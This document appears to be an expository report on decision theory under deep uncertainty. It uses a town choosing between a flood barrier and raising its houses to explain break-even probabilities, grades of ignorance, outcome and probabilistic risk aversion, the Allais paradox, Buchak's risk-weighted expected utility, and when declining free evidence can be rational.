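# Choosing strategies that depend on favourable unknowns under deep uncertainty

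## What it means to rely on an unknown

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, town or government, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Some strategies work only if the world has a feature that nobody can yet confirm, such as ground that will bear the weight or a future technology that will arrive in time. A *favourable condition* is a feature that nobody yet knows to hold and without which a given strategy fails or does much worse. *Reliance* means choosing a strategy whose success depends on a favourable condition over one that depends on it less. This report is about when reliance is rational.

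Australia faced a choice of this sort in the 1920s, when the prickly pear, a non-native cactus, was spreading. One proposed remedy was to release a moth in the hope that it would eat the plant. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, gives a simplified version in which the alternative is to keep uprooting the cactus by hand. Releasing the moth works much better if it eats the pear, but if it doesn't, the effort is wasted and the pear still thrives. The moth did wipe out the cactus. However, other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly, so this success does not settle whether the release was a sensible bet at the time.

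### The barrier example

From here on, this report uses a simpler example. A town on a flood plain can build a flood barrier, which protects it very well if the ground underneath is sound but is useless otherwise. The town can instead raise its houses, which helps less than a barrier on sound ground but works on any ground.

| | Ground is sound | Ground is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | 100 | 0 |
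| Raise the houses | 40 | 40 |

The rows are *acts*, the things the town can do. The columns are *states*, possible conditions outside the town's control that affect how an act turns out. Exactly one state is true. Each cell is an *outcome*, and its number is a *utility*, a measure of how good that outcome is.

The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home averages 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella averages 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

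That average is the *expected utility* of an act. To get it, multiply the utility of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the probability that the ground is sound, the barrier has an expected utility of 100*p* and raising the houses has 40. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, the *break-even probability*. The town should rely on the ground by building the barrier if *p* is higher than this, and raise the houses if it is lower.

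The same reasoning gives a formula for any choice with two acts and two states. Let G be what the relying strategy gains over the alternative if the favourable condition holds, and L what it loses against the alternative if the condition fails. Relying on the condition is worthwhile when *p*G is greater than (1 − *p*)L, so the break-even probability is L / (L + G). For the barrier, G is 60 and L is 40. Thoma's *Decision Theory* has a case with the same structure, in which a year living on a boat is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, against 100 for staying at home. G is then 100 and L is 80, so the break-even probability is about 0.44. Thoma's would-be sailor puts the chance of a seaworthy boat at one half and therefore goes, since going has an expected value of 110, against 100 for staying.

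### Likelihood, ruin and the alternative

People tend to argue about whether a risky plan will work, but that is only one of the formula's three inputs. The other two are how bad failure would be and what the town could achieve by doing something else. Changing these two greatly shifts the break-even probability.

| Version of the example | Barrier, sound ground | Barrier, unsound ground | Alternative | Break-even probability |
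|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Poor alternative | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Ruinous failure | 100 | −900 | 40 | 0.94 |

In the second version, the houses are too old to raise, so the town's only alternative to the barrier is sandbags, which are certain to yield a utility of 5. If the ground has just a 10% chance of being sound, the barrier will very probably fail, but the town should still build it because its expected utility is 10. In the third version, a barrier on bad ground gives way suddenly and drowns people who would otherwise have left in time. If the ground is 90% likely to be sound, the barrier will very probably work, but its expected utility is 90 − 90 = 0, well below the 40 from raising the houses. A plan's chance of working is therefore not enough to decide for or against it, because the decision also depends on the alternatives and on how much harm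 failure would do.

The possibility of ruin raises the break-even probability, but under expected utility theory it never rules out reliance entirely. One of the theory's axioms, *continuity*, implies that for any bad outcome, some probability of success short of certainty makes the gamble acceptable. Many people resist this when the bad outcome is death, because they feel that no odds would get them to stake their life for £10. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, replies that the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which also carries a small risk of death. The reply works well for tiny risks, but it does not show how to choose the number in the cell marked −900, and the result in the third version depends almost entirely on that number.

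### What the break-even probability leaves out

The figure of 0.4 applies to an agent who maximises expected value, counting 100 as exactly two and a half times as good as 40 and weighting each outcome by its probability. A more cautious town might want better odds, possibly for more than one kind of reason.

The figure also covers only the two acts in the table, and a real town would have more. It might drill test bores first. At *p* = 0.4, where the two original acts tie at 40, a perfectly reliable test would let the town build on sound ground and raise the houses otherwise, for an expected 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. The test is therefore worth up to 24 to the town. The town could also look for a *hedge*, an action that limits the loss if the ground turns out to be bad, such as raising only the lowest houses. When someone defends a long shot by arguing that every alternative is worse, checking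 whether they have left out any alternatives is as important as checking the odds.

Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its standard form in 1954, distinguished the "small world" of a table like this one from the "grand world" that contains everything relevant to the agent. Thoma takes a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which an agent may rationally use the small table to the extent that the agent is justified in believing the large one would lead to the same choice. This test is fairly hard for a two-by-two table about a flood barrier to meet.

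It also matters whether the gamble is repeated. A national government with a hundred such towns can build a hundred barriers, expect the successes and failures to average out, and count on roughly 100*p* per town, whereas a single town gets either 100 or 0. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) thought it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any one gamble as wholly isolated from the others in a lifetime. He allowed one exception, for a decision that puts the person's whole fortune or life at stake. Many of the strategies that raise the problem of reliance fall under this exception.

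Above all, the break-even probability is something to compare *p* with, and the town may not have a *p*.

### Four grades of ignorance

The mildest grade is *known odds*. A player who bets on number 5 at European roulette knows that the chance of winning is 1 in 37, because the wheel has 37 pockets. Stefánsson extends the category to cases where it is reasonable to act as if one knew the odds, such as when a patient learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million relevantly similar people. The town would be in this position if engineers had built a thousand barriers on the same clay and recorded how many held.

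*Ambiguity* means not knowing what the probabilities are. Someone betting on a football match can list the possible results but can't calculate their probabilities by counting, as one can with the pockets on a roulette wheel. In Stefánsson's example, the bettor may know that a hot-headed midfielder gets a red card in a tenth of all games, but not what mood the player will be in on the day. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, describes ambiguity more formally as a case where the agent considers several mechanisms that might be generating the results, each with its own probabilities, and does not know which is the true one. Suppose the town commissions two competent surveys, and one puts the chance of sound ground at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The break-even probability lies between them, so the better choice depends on which survey is right. Researchers have long disputed how to choose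 in such cases, and the dispute has its own literature.

The third grade is *deep uncertainty*. The standard definition comes from three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term for decisions in which the experts are ignorant of, or the people involved disagree about,

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces are related,
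2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, and/or
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The worked example for this definition is global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, where all three are in dispute. The town would be deeply uncertain if its engineers disagreed about whether the subsoil or the groundwater determines if a barrier holds, and its residents disagreed about whether life behind a wall is worth 100. The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so a group can be deeply uncertain even if each member feels sure. Because of the "and/or", any one of the three is enough, so a bad case of ambiguity already qualifies under the second. The boundary between ambiguity and deep uncertainty is therefore blurred, but in a plain case of ambiguity the parties still share a decision table and lack only the probabilities, while under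 deep uncertainty they may not share a table either.

Knight had made an earlier, simpler distinction. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics of past cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any group of similar cases. Other writers have since coined terms such as "hard uncertainty" and "radical uncertainty", which Gutfraind (2023) observes, in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, mean roughly what Knight meant by "uncertainty". Knight also conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case, because people turn their opinion into a rough probability and act on it as they would on any other. Later users of the distinction often omit this concession.

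*Unawareness* is the last grade, in which the agent lacks even a rough probability because it has not thought of the possibility. In the prickly-pear story, the simplified decision-maker considers a moth that eats the cactus and a moth that does not. The decision table has no column for a moth that becomes a pest itself and eats native plants. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor the possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so unawareness can result from absent-mindedness as well as from the limits of science. In another of their examples, Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when nobody choosing between hydropower and imported coal was thinking about the climate. The decision was arguably right, but the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

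Standard decision theory has no place for states the agent has not listed. As Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, it treats every listed state as possible and every other state as impossible. Adding a "none of the above" column to the decision table would require someone to specify how well each act would do there. Dominitz and Manski suggest placing upper and lower bounds on those outcomes, which helps only as far as the agent has some basis for the bounds. A *model violation* occurs when the true state is one that the agent's model had ruled out, and it can work in the agent's favour.

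### Two opposite errors

An agent can make two opposite mistakes about a favourable condition. The first is *wishful planning*, which means relying on the condition without considering how probable it is, or when the agent believes its probability is below break-even. The second is rejecting a strategy because its favourable condition is unproven, when no other strategy could work and the odds, though poor, justify it.

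Both errors often come from dropping a column. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the list of states shrinks to one when a decision-maker settles on a single theory and discards its rivals, by Occam's razor for example. Suppose the town council decides that the ground is sound. The right-hand column disappears, and the barrier beats the houses by 100 to 40 in the only column left. Dominitz and Manski warn of this effect, in which too short a list of states makes some acts look inferior in every state when they are not. An engineer who tells the council that it cannot assume the ground is sound is right. But if the council drops the barrier for that reason alone, it has assumed that the ground is unsound, and it has no more justification for removing the left-hand column than it had for removing the right-hand one.

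Knight attributed both caution and reliance on luck to temperament. Some people "want to be sure" and hardly take chances, while others are disposed to "trust in one's luck" and act on assumptions in which they have too little confidence to justify acting. The same person can show both tendencies. Knight cites Adam Smith's observation that people will stake a small sum on a large prize at terrible odds, then refuse a near-certain gain that carries a small chance of a larger loss, even when the expected value is in their favour.

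Governments are also prone to both. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy carefully tuned to a best guess may fail if the future turns out differently. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) worry that the same uncertainty paralyses some leaders.

Either error is easy to spot when the odds are known, because anyone can compare *p* with the break-even probability, but it is harder to spot when they are unknown. A council with one survey that puts the probability at 0.3 and another that puts it at 0.6 might reasonably build the barrier or raise the houses, and a critic could not show from the numbers alone that it had made either error. The critic would have a case if the council had chosen the barrier first and then looked for the survey that supported it.

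## Risk aversion about outcomes and risk aversion about probabilities

A council that knows the odds exactly might still think 0.40 is too low a threshold. Suppose its engineers agree that the ground is 50% likely to be sound. The barrier then has the higher expected utility, 50 against 40, but some councillors prefer the certain 40. They could have two different reasons. They might think that protecting the first part of the town matters more than protecting the rest, so that 100 is not two and a half times as good as 40. Or they might agree that 100 is that much better but think that an even chance of doing better should count for less than half as much as doing better for certain.

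To keep these reasons apart, in this section we change the numbers in the barrier example from utilities to amounts of a good. Each number is now how many homes stay dry in the next great flood, and how much the town values that many dry homes is a separate question.

### Valuing the first homes most

In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli posed a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the average winnings (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play once. Gabriel Cramer and Bernoulli's cousin Daniel independently suggested that people judge a gamble by the average utility of the winnings, and that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth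 twice a gain of $1,000. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1990) puts the game's value at about $9 for someone who has $50,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

*Outcome risk aversion* is caution that comes from valuing each further unit of a good less than the one before. The utility function *u* is then *concave*, meaning its graph flattens as the amount of the good grows. Someone with a concave utility function always prefers getting a gamble's average amount for certain to taking the gamble.

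Suppose the town's utility is the square root of the number of dry homes. Then 100 dry homes have a utility of 10 and 40 have a utility of 6.32. The barrier has an expected utility of 10*p*, so the break-even probability rises from 0.40 to 0.632, and at even odds the town would raise its houses.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured this kind of caution by how sharply the curve bends, using the index −*u*″(*x*)/*u*′(*x*), where *u*′ is the slope of the curve and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For the square root, the index is 1/(2*x*), so the town is less cautious when more homes are already safe.

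John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory an axiomatic basis in 1944, inferred an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles. As Stefánsson and Bradley explain in *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017), if someone is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and otherwise C, then B's utility must lie three quarters of the way from C's to A's. A town that is indifferent between 40 dry homes and a 0.632 chance of 100 therefore gives 40 homes a utility of 63.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, whatever the reason for its caution. If the utilities in the original table were measured this way, the utility of 40 already reflects all the town's caution, and requiring a probability above 0.40 counts that caution twice.

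Critics reply that the method treats two different attitudes as one. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson, in which a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense, because he has trained himself not to mind risk and extra copies are of almost no use to him. Someone else might refuse the same swap simply because they dislike gambling.

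Arrow and Savage both denied that the utilities used to explain risky choices measure how good the outcomes are in themselves. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) argues for a single notion of utility that has meaning even without gambles. He compares it with mass, which became central to physics only once different ways of measuring it produced the same result. If Wakker is right, a town could value homes equally and still be risk-averse.

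### Discounting the chance of doing better

*Probabilistic risk aversion* is caution that comes from giving the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. For an act with two possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, the value is

u(low) + r(*p*) × [u(high) − u(low)]

The agent starts from what the act guarantees and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(*p*) instead of its probability *p*. The *risk function* r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. The agent is cautious if r(*p*) is below *p* and favours long shots if it is above *p*.

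Suppose the town values every dry home equally but has r(*p*) = *p*². The barrier is then worth 100*p*² and raising the houses is worth 40, so the break-even probability is again 0.632. Square-root utility and a squared probability always give the same break-even point when failure yields nothing and the alternative is certain, so we could not tell from a record of many such choices which kind of caution a town had. A town with both kinds would want a probability of at least 0.795.

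With more than two outcomes, the agent ranks them from worst to best and applies r to the *cumulative* probability of each step, which is the chance of doing at least that well:

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome and P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak considers an act with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(*p*) = *p*², the act's value is 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14, compared with an expected utility of 4.8.

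Shrinking each outcome's own probability, as some psychologists did from the late 1940s, would be simpler, but it leads to absurd choices. Suppose the ground is 70% likely to be sound, so that the barrier is worth 0.49 × 100 = 49. Now suppose that sound ground is equally likely to be clay or rock, and that on rock the barrier would save 101 homes instead of 100. The barrier is now better, but if the town squares each outcome's probability separately, its value falls to 0.35² × 100 + 0.35² × 101, or about 24.6. If the town squares the cumulative probabilities instead, the value rises slightly, as it should, to 49 + 0.35² × 1, or about 49.1.

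Weighting each probability separately breaks the rule of *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone accepts that an agent should prefer the dominating gamble. Wakker credits Peter Fishburn with the first published proof, in 1978, that weighting single probabilities breaks this rule. The economist John Quiggin noticed the same problem and fixed it by weighting cumulative probabilities instead.

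Several theories use the repaired formula. Menahem Yaari's *dual theory* of 1987 reverses Bernoulli's by making utility linear in money and putting all the caution in the weights. Wakker's paper allows both kinds of caution and shows how to measure each from choices without assuming anything about the other. The philosopher Lara Buchak set out *risk-weighted expected utility theory* in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. It has the same form as Quiggin's theory, as Easwaran points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026). Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak's theory is about how they may rationally choose, and its probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

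Wakker also admits that an outcome can improve a great deal without any change in its weight, but that its weight may jump as soon as the outcome overtakes another in the ranking. He calls this ad hoc and thinks the formula can never be more than an approximation.

### Two changes that separate the attitudes

The two cautious towns agree about the original barrier. They come apart when something else in their situation changes.

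Suppose first that another 100 homes stand on a hill and will stay dry regardless. The barrier now leaves either 200 or 100 homes dry, and raising the houses leaves 140 dry. For the town with square-root utility, the break-even probability is (√140 − √100) / (√200 − √100), or 0.442. This town minds the gamble less because 100 homes are safe either way. For the town that squares probabilities, the extra homes add 100 to the value of both acts, so the break-even probability is still 0.632.

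Now suppose there is no hill, and the national government will toss a coin to decide whether to build a reservoir upstream. All 100 homes will stay dry if the coin lands heads, whatever the town has done, and the town faces the original problem if it lands tails. The town with square-root utility still needs *p* to be at least 0.632 to choose the barrier, because heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts. The barrier now gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.5*p* of 100 dry homes, which the town that squares probabilities values at 100 × (0.5 + 0.5*p*)². That town values raising the houses at 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55. The two acts tie when (0.5 + 0.5*p*)² = 0.55, that is, when *p* is 0.483.

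| What else happens | Square-root utility | Linear utility, r(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original example) | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 100 more homes dry in every case | 0.442 | 0.632 |
| Coin toss: heads means 100 dry homes | 0.632 | 0.483 |
| Coin toss: heads means 40 dry homes | 0.632 | 0.766 |
| Coin toss: heads means 0 dry homes | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The coin toss is the more dependable test. Some concave utility functions have the same Arrow–Pratt index at every level of wealth, and a town with one of those would not react to the homes on the hill either. But no expected-utility maximiser changes its choice because of a coin toss that affects both acts equally.

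### The Allais paradox and the sure-thing principle

The last two rows of the table contain a famous puzzle. Suppose the ground is 70% likely to be sound. The town that squares probabilities raises its houses if heads would leave 40 homes dry, but builds the barrier if heads would leave none dry. This is puzzling because the town's choice makes no difference in either row if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, each act has the same prospects in both rows.

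The French economist Maurice Allais found the same pattern in choices about money in 1953. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because it guarantees $1 million. They also prefer L3 to L4 because the chance of winning is small either way and $5 million is much more than $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences, because choosing L2 over L1 requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and choosing L3 over L4 requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be less than that sum.

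The two pairs differ only in the last column, where the lotteries in each pair pay the same. Savage's *sure-thing principle* is that a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Machina gives the usual argument for a closely related principle, using a coin that pays a fixed prize on tails and gives the agent a choice between two gambles on heads. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case the agent is in effect just choosing between the gambles, so it should choose as it would without the coin.

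Risk-weighted expected utility theory allows the Allais preferences. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) reports Buchak's figures, which use r(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. L2 is then worth more than L1 (1 against 0.9901), and L3 more than L4 (0.02 against 0.0121). Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) gives the general condition that the step from a 99% chance to certainty must carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. With r(*p*) = *p*², the step to certainty carries over nine times as much weight.

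Savage made the Allais choices when he first saw the problem, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Most people do not change their minds as he did. Machina cites three experiments from 1968 to 1974 in which subjects read written arguments for and against the principle, and none found a predominant shift towards expected utility. These results are better evidence than first reactions alone because they show that the preference persists after an explanation of its supposed flaw, though they do not settle whether it is rational.

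### Whether discounting a chance is rational

Buchak argues that an agent choosing means to an end makes three judgements: how much it values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far to favour a guaranteed minimum over the chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory fixes the third judgement for everyone, since it weights each possible improvement in proportion to its probability. On Buchak's view, two councils that agree about the ground and about the value of each dry home could rationally differ on whether to build the barrier.

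One argument for a separate risk function is that concave utility explains everyday caution badly. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Nobody is that cautious, and a risk function avoids this implication. For example, someone with linear utility and r(0.5) = 0.47 refuses the small bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,130.

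Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks Rabin's theorem damages expected utility theory less than it seems to. Applied to one person at one time, the theorem's premise is about what that person now prefers at a range of imagined wealth levels. Armendt might refuse the $110 bet today, but judges that it would be worth taking for someone $100,000 richer. A person who thinks this does not satisfy the premise, so the absurd conclusion does not follow. The reply seems right, but it requires an oddly shaped concave utility curve, which bends noticeably over $100 and then almost stops bending.

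The case for the sure-thing principle is stronger when the agent learns things in stages. Suppose *p* is 0.55 and heads on a coin toss would mean that all 100 homes are dry. Before the toss, the town that squares probabilities wants to commit to the barrier, because it values that at 60 and raising the houses at 55. If it waits and the coin lands tails, it faces the original problem, where it chooses the barrier only if *p* is at least 0.632, so it raises the houses. The town changes its mind even though it knew the coin might land tails and the toss gives no information about the ground.

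Buchak answers that such an agent can be *resolute*, making a plan at the start and keeping to it, or *sophisticated*, predicting its own later choices and planning around them. Buchak holds that either policy makes the agent rational over time, but the philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this for the sophisticated policy. If the coin landed tails, a resolute town would have to build a barrier that it would by then prefer not to build, and councils may be bad at keeping to such plans.

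### Attempts to bring the attitude back into utility

Some critics accept the cautious choices but deny that they require a new theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. In an earlier blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he includes the act in the description of its outcome. The agent can then value "100 dry homes as a result of building the barrier" differently from 100 dry homes that were never in doubt. At *p* = 0.7 with a squared risk function, a good outcome of the barrier gets r(0.7)/0.7 = 0.7 of its normal utility, which makes 100 dry homes worth 70. The expected utility is 0.7 × 70 = 49, the same as Buchak's formula gives.

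Pettigrew defends this with a moral example adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone can rationally think a death is worse when they cause it themselves than when someone else does, so the value of an outcome can depend on the act that led to it. Winning something by luck could likewise be worth less than getting it for certain.

Buchak objects that the redescribed utilities do not correspond to anything the agent cares about, and the barrier example illustrates why. Pettigrew's method multiplies the utility of success by 0.7 and the utility of failure by (1 − 0.49)/0.3 = 1.7. On the original scale, this gives success a new utility of 70 and failure 0. But a utility scale has no natural zero, so adding 100 to every original utility should change nothing of substance. Success then gets 0.7 × 200 = 140 and failure gets 1.7 × 100 = 170. Failure now ranks above success, even though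 the town's preferences between acts are the same as before. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks there is a fact about which outcome the town prefers, though it matters less to someone who treats utilities only as a way to represent choices.

Pettigrew also argues that the value an agent puts on an act should be a good estimate of how the act will turn out. Consider a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each paying 100 on a fair coin. An expected-utility maximiser values each at 50, while an agent who squares probabilities values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the total squared error is 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak accepts that the second agent's valuations are worse as a set of estimates, but points out that this does not show the agent will ever choose an act that is worse in every state. Easwaran,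 for a different purpose, treats the resemblance between an act's expected utility and an estimate of its outcome as a convenience that a way of comparing acts does not have to preserve. If that is correct, Pettigrew judges the risk function by a standard it need not meet.

Stefánsson and Bradley agree that caution about risk differs from valuing extra units less, but they find it strange to say, as Buchak does, that this caution is neither a belief nor a desire. Someone who would rather hold $5 than a bet worth $5 on average wants the world to be a certain way, and acts to make it so, for instance by hedging. They therefore let the agent have desires about chances themselves. The town can then value a 70% chance of 100 dry homes directly, at above or below 70% of the value of having them.

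Unlike Buchak's formula, their approach distinguishes between real chances and uncertainty about facts that are already settled. A barrier whose success depends on next year's rainfall has some real chance of working. If its success depends instead on whether the ground is sound, its chance is already either one or zero, but the town doesn't know which. In their framework, the town may treat these cases differently even if it is 70% confident of success in both, which also lets them explain ambiguity aversion.

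### Stakes, background luck and the worst case

Armendt questions whether one risk function should govern every choice an agent makes. In one gamble, an agent might gain or lose 10 units of utility, roughly the value of an unexpected $100. In another, the agent might gain or lose a billion, where the loss is something like slow death by torture. Buchak's theory requires the same weights in both. Armendt sees no reason why more caution about the second gamble would be irrational, and compares the requirement to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they do so in the same way on every road. The worry matters for reliance because a town might reasonably gamble on a footbridge but refuse the same odds on its flood defences.

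Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, make the same complaint about both theories and add another about Buchak's. It violates *Betweenness*, which they think rational agents should satisfy: an agent who is indifferent between two options should value a random choice between them the same as either one. At *p* = 0.632, the town that squares probabilities values both the barrier and the raised houses at 40. If it tosses a coin to choose, it has about a 32% chance of 100 dry homes, a 50% chance of 40 and an 18% chance of none, and it values this mixture at only 33. Wakker had already proved that an agent is averse to such mixtures exactly when its risk function curves upwards, as *p*² does, so probabilistic risk aversion always involves this aversion. Wakker treats the aversion as what probabilistic risk aversion is, while Williamson and Bottomley treat it as a reason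 to reject Buchak's theory.

Their alternative is *weighted-linear utility theory*. Each outcome has a weight that depends on the outcome, not on its rank. To value an act, we multiply each outcome's probability by its weight, rescale the products to sum to one, and use them to average the utilities. If no dry homes has about 2.6 times the weight of 100 or 40 dry homes, the break-even probability for the barrier is again 0.632. The weights can grow with the stakes, so the town could treat the footbridge and the flood defences differently.

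In Buchak's theory, a gamble's value can depend on how finely its outcomes are described, and Thoma and Weisberg's objection starts there. Expected utility theory lets an agent replace several outcomes with their average without changing the gamble's value. Buchak's theory does not. For an agent who squares probabilities, a gamble with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9. If the agent first merges the two lower outcomes into one, valued at their risk-weighted 1/4, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that the theory applies to complete descriptions of how things might turn out, which Savage called the grand world, and not to the small tables that motivated it.

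In the grand world, even someone who is certain to receive $1 million can't be certain how well their life will go. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize in Allais's lotteries with a bell curve of possible lives centred on the prize's utility. They use a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million is worth 1, and consider this implausibly small. An agent who squares probabilities then values the gamble, L1, at 0.900 and the sure $1 million, L2, at 0.887, so it takes the gamble, as an expected-utility maximiser would. The usual Allais preferences return only if one assumes even less background luck or a very specific risk function.

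The reservoir coin toss had a similar effect, cutting the town's break-even probability from 0.632 to 0.483. A real town always faces some similar uncertainty, such as the state of its economy or the next change of government, so 0.632 is probably too high for it even if its attitude to risk is rational. Thoma and Weisberg consider the reply that agents may decide for themselves how much detail counts. The town could then keep its caution, but its choice would depend on how much detail it included when describing the future.

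They also think the squared function is extreme. An agent with that function and linear utility in dollars would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. The function is useful for showing how the two attitudes differ, but it is a poor guide to how much caution is sensible.

The *maximin* rule is to choose the act with the best worst outcome and ignore everything else. Buchak had noted that maximin can be treated as the limit of risk aversion, but only by giving better outcomes no weight, so that improving them no longer makes an act better. Easwaran keeps every weight positive and makes the weight on the worst outcome infinite, for example by using −log(1 − *w*) as the risk function. A town with this attitude will not build the barrier unless good ground is certain, because 0 is worse than 40. If it had to choose between two barriers that both fail on bad ground,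 however, it would prefer the one that saves more homes on good ground, whereas a town that followed maximin would be indifferent. This attitude violates the continuity axiom and rules out relying on any favourable condition whose failure would leave the agent worse off than its safest alternative.

### Declining to look further

The two kinds of caution also lead to different views about evidence. An agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free and relevant evidence before choosing. Philosophers usually credit this theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and notes that Frank Ramsey also knew it but never published it.

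After seeing the evidence, the agent will choose the act with the highest expected utility on its updated probabilities. On those probabilities, this act is at least as good as the one it would have chosen without looking. The updated expected utility of the act chosen without looking, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probabilities, equals its original expected utility. So looking first is at least as good as not looking, and it is better if some result would improve the choice. This proof assumes that the agent is sure to update correctly and that looking does not itself reduce utility.

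The averaging step fails when the agent weights probabilities. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that looking for more evidence can then be a mistake if the risk of a misleading result outweighs the gain from an accurate one.

In the barrier example, suppose the ground is 80% likely to be sound, and a free test bore gives a bad result on half of unsound sites and a fifth of sound ones. After a bad result, the probability of sound ground is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.615. This is below 0.632, so both cautious towns would raise their houses.

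| | Build without testing | Test, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 8.00 | 8.04 |
| Linear utility, r(*p*) = *p*² | 64 | 57 |

The town with square-root utility gains slightly from the test. The town that squares probabilities should refuse the test even though it is free. Testing raises that town's chance of saving at least 40 homes from 0.8 to 0.9. But a false alarm would make it give up the barrier, so its chance of saving all 100 falls from 0.8 to 0.64. When the town squares these probabilities, the loss outweighs the gain. It could avoid the loss by testing and ignoring a bad result, but it knows it would not ignore one.

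Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) extend the argument from practical choice to belief. They argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for an agent that only wants accurate beliefs. They show that this conflicts with the natural thought that there is something wrong with avoiding evidence. A reader who is more confident in that thought than in the rationality of the Allais preferences could use the argument against Buchak's theory.

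Buchak welcomes the result and uses it to explain faith, in religion and in ordinary life. *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* defines having faith in a claim as ending the search for further evidence and acting on the claim, rather than believing it more strongly than the evidence supports. *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) describes faith as committing to a risky act before examining more evidence. A person might have this kind of faith in a friend's promise, or a town might have it in its ground.

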